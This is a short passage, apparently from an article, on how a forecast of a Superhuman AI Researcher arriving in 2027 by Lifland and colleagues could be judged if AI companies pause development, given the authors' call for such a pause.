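This makes the forecast harder to grade. If companies pause in early 2027 and no Superhuman AI Researcher arrives that year, nobody will be able to tell from the date alone whether one would have arrived without the pause. Lifland and colleagues think companies aren't on track to make such an AI safe, and they want the industry to pause. If it does, the best test of their forecast will be how AI's abilities grew up to that point.
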